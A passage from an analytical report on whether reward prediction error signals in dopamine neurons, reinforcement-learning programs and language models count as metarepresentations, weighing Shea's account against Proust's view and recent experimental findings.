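This explanation does not carry over easily to reward prediction errors. It accounts for a choice by the strength of the animal's expectations, but the error signal changes those expectations. A deflationist could still say that a dip in dopamine is just a bad feeling about the lever, but would then have to explain why the size of the dip depends on what the animal expected.

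In a discussion under *How does metacognition work?*, Proust calls her view strongly incompatible with Carruthers's. She accepts that animals and young children have genuine metacognition, but denies that it requires metarepresentation. For Proust (2019), a metarepresentation refers to the meaning of a proposition, and a creature needs concepts of mental states to form one but not to have feelings. *What kind of information do feelings express?* describes feelings as "expressive" representations, which are evaluative and non-conceptual and come with a tendency to act. According to *The Extension of the Indicator-Function of Feelings*, a commentary on Proust's work, their function is to signal the result of a comparison, which makes them sound much like prediction errors.

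Shea's test does not mention concepts or propositions. If that is his only difference with Proust, they could agree about everything in the rat's brain and still use "metarepresentation" differently. But some feelings also differ in substance from the error signal. A feeling of confidence may depend on how quickly an answer comes to mind. Speed is not a representational property, so a feeling that concerned only speed would fail Shea's test, as the remark about the dot-matrix printer does. The error signal, however, depends on how much reward the animal expects. Proust could therefore be right about many feelings even if Shea is right about the error signal.

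In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, Shea later drew on Proust's work to explain what happens when a person draws a conclusion. A student can understand every line of a proof and still not see why one line follows from the last. Shea suggests that the student is missing a feeling that the step from one thought to the next is reliable. This feeling affects what the thinker does, as when uncertainty makes someone stop and check. The missing element can't simply be the belief that the line follows, because young children and animals may lack the concepts for that belief, and the belief would become another premise whose connection with the conclusion the student would also have to grasp. Shea also discusses metacognition in chapter 8 of *Concepts at the Interface*.

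Shea describes such feelings as "more than merely first order", though they fall short of a belief about one's own thinking. The 2014 paper is less guarded about reward errors. The cases differ, because the feelings are conscious and concern the reliability of a process, not a represented amount. Still, a reliable inference tends to lead from true thoughts to true thoughts, and truth is a representational property. A feeling that is correct only when an inference is reliable would therefore seem to pass the 2014 paper's test for metarepresentation.

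Fernández Velasco and Loev (2024), in *Metacognitive Feelings*, propose that the valence of a metacognitive feeling (how good or bad it feels) corresponds to how fast the brain expects its prediction errors in a mental task to shrink. They also hold that these feelings both describe the person's situation and direct a response, which resembles the two kinds of content Shea attributes to reward prediction errors. Their theory concerns prediction errors in general, so it parallels Shea's claim but is not independent evidence for it.

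### The cruxes

Part of the dispute is about words. Someone who reserves "metarepresentation" for thoughts that use concepts, or who calls error signals evaluations, can reject Shea's conclusion while accepting almost all of his account of how the signal works.

A more substantial question is whether the animal's estimate is part of the signal's content or only determines which amount the signal is about. The answer depends on how much of what explains a signal's usefulness must be part of its content, and theories of content differ on this.

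The other substantial question is whether the signal instructs the brain to revise an estimate or only causes a change. If it instructs, that alone is enough for Shea's conclusion. The answer is partly empirical, because it depends on what dopamine changes in the brain.

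## Whether dopamine neurons and artificial agents carry such a signal

Shea's argument applies to any system that stores an estimate, compares it with feedback, and uses the result to correct the estimate. When he wrote, dopamine neurons looked like a clear case. Neuroscientists have since switched these neurons on and off in behaving animals, and some of the results do not fit the simple model. They don't apply Shea's test to their findings, so the judgments below about what would count as a metarepresentation, in brains and in artificial agents, are this report's analysis.

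### Evidence that the signal changes predictions

The 1997 recordings showed what makes dopamine neurons fire, but if the firing instructs the brain to revise an estimate, it must also cause the revision. Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, reviews the evidence that it does. When experimenters repeatedly excite the neurons just after a stimulus, the neurons begin to respond to the stimulus. If the experimenters then leave out the excitation, firing dips when it was due. So the excitation seems to create a prediction, which the brain compares with what happens next.

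Schultz also argues that the signal measures what a reward is worth to the animal. Researchers used monkeys' choices between gambles to work out how much they valued different amounts of juice. The same surplus of 0.15 ml produced a larger dopamine response in the range where extra juice mattered more to them. The estimate would then be about subjective value instead of millilitres, but the signal could still be about that estimate.

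### Learning about events that have no value

Rats can learn that one neutral event follows another. In a procedure called sensory preconditioning, a rat hears a tone followed by a click, with no reward, and its behaviour doesn't change. The experimenter then pairs the click with food. If the rat now goes to the food cup when it hears the tone, it seems to have learned earlier that the tone leads to the click. According to *Preconditioned cues have no value*, this design is particularly good at separating knowledge of how events are connected from value attached directly to a cue.

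On the standard model, dopamine should play no part in the first stage, because there is no reward and every estimate is zero, so the error is zero too. Sharpe, Chang and colleagues (2017) found otherwise in *Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations*. Their first experiment used a version of blocking, in which rats learned little about an added cue because one neutral cue already predicted another. The rats did learn about the added cue when the researchers activated dopamine neurons with light. In a second experiment, suppressing the neurons' firing at the transition between two neutral cues prevented the normal learning.

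*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports two tests of whether the artificial bursts simply made the cue valuable, as a defender of the standard model could argue. In the first, stimulation made rats go to the food cup more often in response to a cue, but the cue did not become a reward in its own right. The second relied on the finding that rats respond less after 48 preconditioning pairings of the neutral cues than after the usual 12. Stimulation brought on this decline sooner, as expected if dopamine strengthens the connection between the cues. If dopamine added value, many stimulations should have increased responding.

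Kahnt and Schoenbaum (2025), in *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors*, review studies of rats and humans and conclude that dopamine signals carry information beyond overall value. One way to account for this is to extend the temporal difference rule so that the brain predicts features of events as well as rewards. Suppose a rat's expectation that a click will follow a tone is 0.3. The click comes, which counts as 1, so the error is 0.7 and the expectation rises. As in the reward case, whether the error signal is correct depends on the estimate that the rat's brain represented, here 0.3. The signal would still be a metarepresentation, but about an estimate of what comes next rather than of reward.

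The extension makes it harder to say which estimate a burst is about. A click might be more likely than expected while the food that comes with it is worse than expected. A single number can't correctly describe both errors, so different neurons would have to signal different errors, or something else in the brain would have to determine which estimate the burst is about.

Fry, Russell and colleagues, in *Devaluing memories of reward* (2025), describe a case that fits Shea's account less well. Mice learned that a sound predicted sugar solution. The researchers later played the sound without the sugar and gave the mice an injection that made them ill. Afterwards the mice drank less sugar solution and their licking suggested that they liked it less, although they had never been ill after drinking it. The sound had apparently brought the taste to mind, and the illness became linked to that memory.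 When the researchers silenced dopamine cells while pairing the sound with illness, the mice later responded to the sugar much like mice that had never been ill.

No sugar arrived during the illness stage, so there was no new taste to compare with the expected one. Fry and colleagues conclude that dopamine helps encode predictions of a reward's sensory features. If it does this by correcting the predictions, Shea's account may still apply. But if dopamine helps bring the taste to mind, in that role it would represent the sugar, and its content would be first-order.

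### Errors that differ between neurons

Shea's model has one error signal, but Schultz reports that dopamine neurons differ in how strongly they respond to positive and negative errors, in a way that matches a version of temporal difference learning with many estimates. Suppose a lever gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. A learner that gives positive errors three times the weight of negative ones settles on an estimate of 0.75, where a positive error of 0.25 with triple weight balances a negative error of 0.75. A learner with the opposite bias settles on 0.25. Neither estimate is the average reward, which is 0.5, but together they reflect how much the rewards vary. Each error signal would be about its own estimate, and Shea would only have to change his description of what those estimates represent.

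Researchers found a more striking kind of variation when they imaged dopamine neurons in mice running through a virtual maze. Towers appeared on the left and right, and the mice got a reward for turning towards the side with more of them. At the end of the maze, most neurons responded similarly to reward. On the way there, some responded to the mouse's position, others to its angle of view, and others to towers on one side.

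The vector model explains this by dividing the value estimate into parts. Suppose the estimate is 0.5, of which the towers seen so far contribute 0.3 and the mouse's position contributes 0.2. Another tower appears, and the contributions change to 0.6 and 0.1. With no reward yet and no discounting, one group of neurons signals +0.3 and another signals −0.1. These add up to +0.2, which is the prediction error in the standard model. The vector model implies that a neuron which responds to towers on the left should respond more strongly when more towers have already appeared on the left than on the right, since another tower on the left then makes a correct choice more likely. The recordings confirmed this prediction.

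The content of each neuron's signal depends on where the separate errors combine. Dopamine neurons branch widely and the dopamine they release spreads, so the errors may mix before they change any connections. In that case, only the total guides learning, and on Shea's approach the total is the best candidate for a signal about the value estimate. In versions of the model where the errors stay separate, each could be about one contribution to the estimate, if that contribution has its own content.

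Some dopamine activity may not be about any estimate. Schultz describes an early burst in response to almost any noticeable stimulus, which comes before the part of the response that tracks the error. He also describes slower changes related to movement and arousal, but argues that this variety does not threaten the error signal's role in learning. *Reward prediction error does not explain movement selectivity in DMS-projecting dopamine neurons* tested whether the activity linked to movement is an error about the value of moving in a particular direction. It rejected this explanation for neurons that project to part of the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions. Shea's conclusion can therefore be true of one component of the dopamine signal but not of dopamine in general.

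### Does dopamine signal causes instead?

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, offer a more radical alternative. A temporal difference learner uses a cue to predict how much reward will follow. In their model, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), the animal looks back from a reward and registers which cues came before it, and dopamine signals how strongly events are causally connected rather than a prediction error.

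*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025) compared the two views. Mice learned that a cue predicted a reward, and the researchers then added extra rewards, either without warning or after a different cue. The table uses invented numbers to show why the comparison is useful.

| Condition | Cues followed by reward | Rewards preceded by the original cue | Observed dopamine response to the original cue |
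|---|---|---|---|
| No extra rewards | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Strong |
| Extra rewards without warning | 10 of 10 | 10 of 20 | Fell |
| Extra rewards after a different cue | 10 of 10 | 10 of 20 | Unchanged |

The last two rows are the same when looking back from the rewards, yet the mice responded differently. A temporal difference model can explain the results if it includes suitable states for the time between trials. Unannounced rewards make that time more valuable, so the cue is less of an improvement over waiting. When a second cue announces the extra rewards, the model assigns much of their value to that cue instead.

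*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends the causal account by arguing that mice may treat two cues that precede the same reward as partly equivalent. If every reward still follows some cue, this shared association survives and protects the original one. This is plausible, but it adds an assumption about how mice group cues that needs to be tested separately.

Other evidence also favours the causal account. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that how much mice learn from each experience is proportional to the time between rewards, so fitting more pairings of cue and reward into an hour produces no more learning overall. This is a serious problem for models with a fixed learning rate. It is less clearly a problem for the idea of an error signal, because a brain might use errors and also adjust how much it learns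 from each one.

Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024), in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity*, raise a different problem. To learn that juice comes a second after a light, a temporal difference learner needs a state for each moment in between. It would need such a series for every stimulus before it knew which ones mattered. They propose that the brain learns these timings, and that dopamine release resembles the prediction error but is not identical to it. They also point out that, in temporal difference learning without discounting, the errors at the cue and the reward should add up to the same total throughout training. Their reanalysis of recordings from 96 neurons did not show this pattern.

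If Cone and colleagues are right, the signal may still be about a stored expectation, but its size would not always match the gap between expected and actual reward, which is a problem for the "by how much" part of Shea's account. The causal account threatens his conclusion more directly. A signal that a light is causally connected with juice is about the light and the juice, so its indicative content is first-order. Its imperative content might still pass Shea's test if it is an instruction to revise a stored association. But that instruction would differ from the one he describes, because it would not come from comparing the association with feedback. The dispute is unresolved, so Shea can no longer treat the reward prediction error account of dopamine as settled.

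### A value network and the program that trains it

People write the learning rules of artificial agents, so we don't have to infer them from recordings. The researchers who developed the vector model also trained a neural network on the mice's virtual maze. The network converted images of the maze into 64 features, which its critic used to predict reward and its actor used to choose between going left, right and forward. The training program calculated the temporal difference error from the critic's predictions and used it to adjust the network. The system therefore had a stored estimate, a comparison and a correction.

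The estimate also has to be a representation. Radical enactivists, who want cognitive science to give up the idea of representation, often cite the control of movement as something that can be explained without it. *From Fly Detectors to Action Control* (2022) argues in response that reinforcement learning explains such control and can be interpreted representationally. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, similarly describe an agent that uses a model of the world to choose actions that maximise expected reward. A representational interpretation could be possible without being needed. But in the maze, the critic's predictions can be too high or too low, and their accuracy helps to explain how the actor learns to make good choices, which is the kind of explanation Shea relies on.

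The error signal's status as a representation is harder to defend on a stricter view, which holds that talk of representation is most useful when one mechanism registers a signal and a separate one, which can also work without that signal, produces the response. When blood becomes too concentrated, for example, the brain releases the hormone vasopressin, which makes the kidneys retain water. Calling the hormone a message adds little, because the kidneys simply react to it. A critic could say that dopamine acts on connections between brain cells in much the same way. The software may fit the stricter view better, because the code that adjusts the network's weights can usually work with many different error signals.

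Even if the error represents something about the critic's estimate, it is unclear whether the error belongs to the agent. If the agent is only the network that chooses actions, the error is outside it, in the training program. Developers often run the finished network with fixed weights and without calculating errors, so nothing in the network plays this role. If the agent is the whole learning system, the error is inside it.

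Shea's test does not settle whether an error signal belongs to an artificial agent, because it concerns only whether one state's correctness depends on another's content. The error could be a metarepresentation in the training program without being one of the agent's own, just as a teacher's comment on a pupil's answer is a metarepresentation but not the pupil's. Whether the system uses the error in its own activity matters more than who wrote the code. If a robot kept correcting its estimates as it worked, and relied on this to succeed, the case for calling the signal its own would be nearly as good as it is for a rat.

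### Training without a stored estimate

Many developers train language models without a value network. In group relative policy optimisation, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the model writes several answers to the same question and a program scores them. Suppose it writes four answers and only the first and last are correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Subtracting the mean, 0.5, gives +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation, also 0.5, gives "advantages" of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes the first and last answers more likely and the other two less likely.

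The program calculated the mean of 0.5 from the four rewards after they came in, and it does not keep that mean for the next question. Nothing in the procedure predicted a reward of 0.5, although the advantages look like prediction errors. An advantage of +1 means that an answer scored one standard deviation above the mean of its group, which is a first-order fact about the scores. If all four answers are correct, the mean is 1 and every advantage is zero, even if the model had nearly always failed on that question before. A learner with a stored estimate would have registered a large positive error.

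A statistician would call the mean an estimate of how often the model answers the question correctly. But the signal changes the model's tendency to give certain answers, not that estimate, and a tendency need not represent anything. The deflationary reading, on which the signal only compares rewards with one another, therefore works well here. It was harder to defend for the rat because electrical stimulation could separate the rat's estimate from the history of rewards, whereas the model has no separate estimate to change.

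A trained network's prediction could replace the mean. The signal would then depend on what that network predicted, and the questions from the previous case would apply again. So knowing that a system was trained by reinforcement learning is not enough to determine whether it has the kind of signal Shea has in mind.

### Error-like signals inside language models

A language model can also learn from rewards described in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Demircan and colleagues studied this in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024). They gave Meta's Llama 3 70B three simple tasks. Two involved choices and rewards, and the third involved learning the structure of a graph (a set of linked points) from observed sequences, without rewards. They analyzed the model with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many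 features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features closely matched temporal difference errors, although the model was trained to predict the next piece of text.

Such a match could be a side effect of something else the model was doing, so Demircan and colleagues intervened on the features. They found that the features played a causal part in computing both the errors and the values of the available actions. This is the best of the three artificial candidates for a signal that belongs to the agent itself, because the comparison happens inside the network while it is choosing.

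It is less certain that the signal *corrects* an estimate. A rat has to store its estimate because it can no longer observe earlier rewards, but the model's prompt still contains its earlier rewards. The model could therefore calculate a new value from the whole record each time instead of revising an old one. An experiment could test this by changing the model's internal value estimate without changing the prompt. If the error feature changed to match, and later value estimates then moved in the direction of the new error, it would be much harder to argue that the feature only compares the rewards in the prompt.

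*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for similar signals when models reason through problems. It identifies "value neurons", whose activity reflects how likely the model is to succeed, and reports that intervening on them impaired the model's reasoning. It also identifies "dopamine neurons", which are more active when the result is better than the value neurons indicated and less active when it is worse. These findings are evidence that the model has an internal estimate of success and a signal that correlates with errors in that estimate. But the interventions on the value neurons don't show that the model uses the dopamine neurons to correct the estimate, and without evidence of this, the name "dopamine neurons" overstates the findings.

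### Why a positive verdict would not show consciousness or self-knowledge

A very simple program could have a signal that passes Shea's test. The program might store an average payout for each of two slot machines, play the one with the higher average, and correct that average after every play. If its averages represent anything, its error signal arguably represents how far the chosen machine's average was from the latest payout. Few people would conclude that the program is conscious.

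Some theories connect consciousness with metarepresentation, but they require more than an error signal. *Learning to be conscious* proposes that the brain learns to redescribe its own activity to itself, and that experience occurs only in a system that has learned to know that it has certain first-order states and to care about some more than others. An error signal can change an estimate without the system knowing that it has that estimate. In the slot machine program, reward is just a number in a calculation, although it may look like something the system cares about.

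The signal also falls well short of self-knowledge. In *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, Langland-Hassan points out that even when an animal declines a question it can't answer, whether it is thinking about its own mind depends on what such thinking requires. A reward prediction error involves even less, since the animal doesn't have to base any decision on its own uncertainty. Similarly, a language model might have an error signal that it could not report. It might also describe its "prediction errors" fluently because it has read about dopamine, whether or not it has such a signal.
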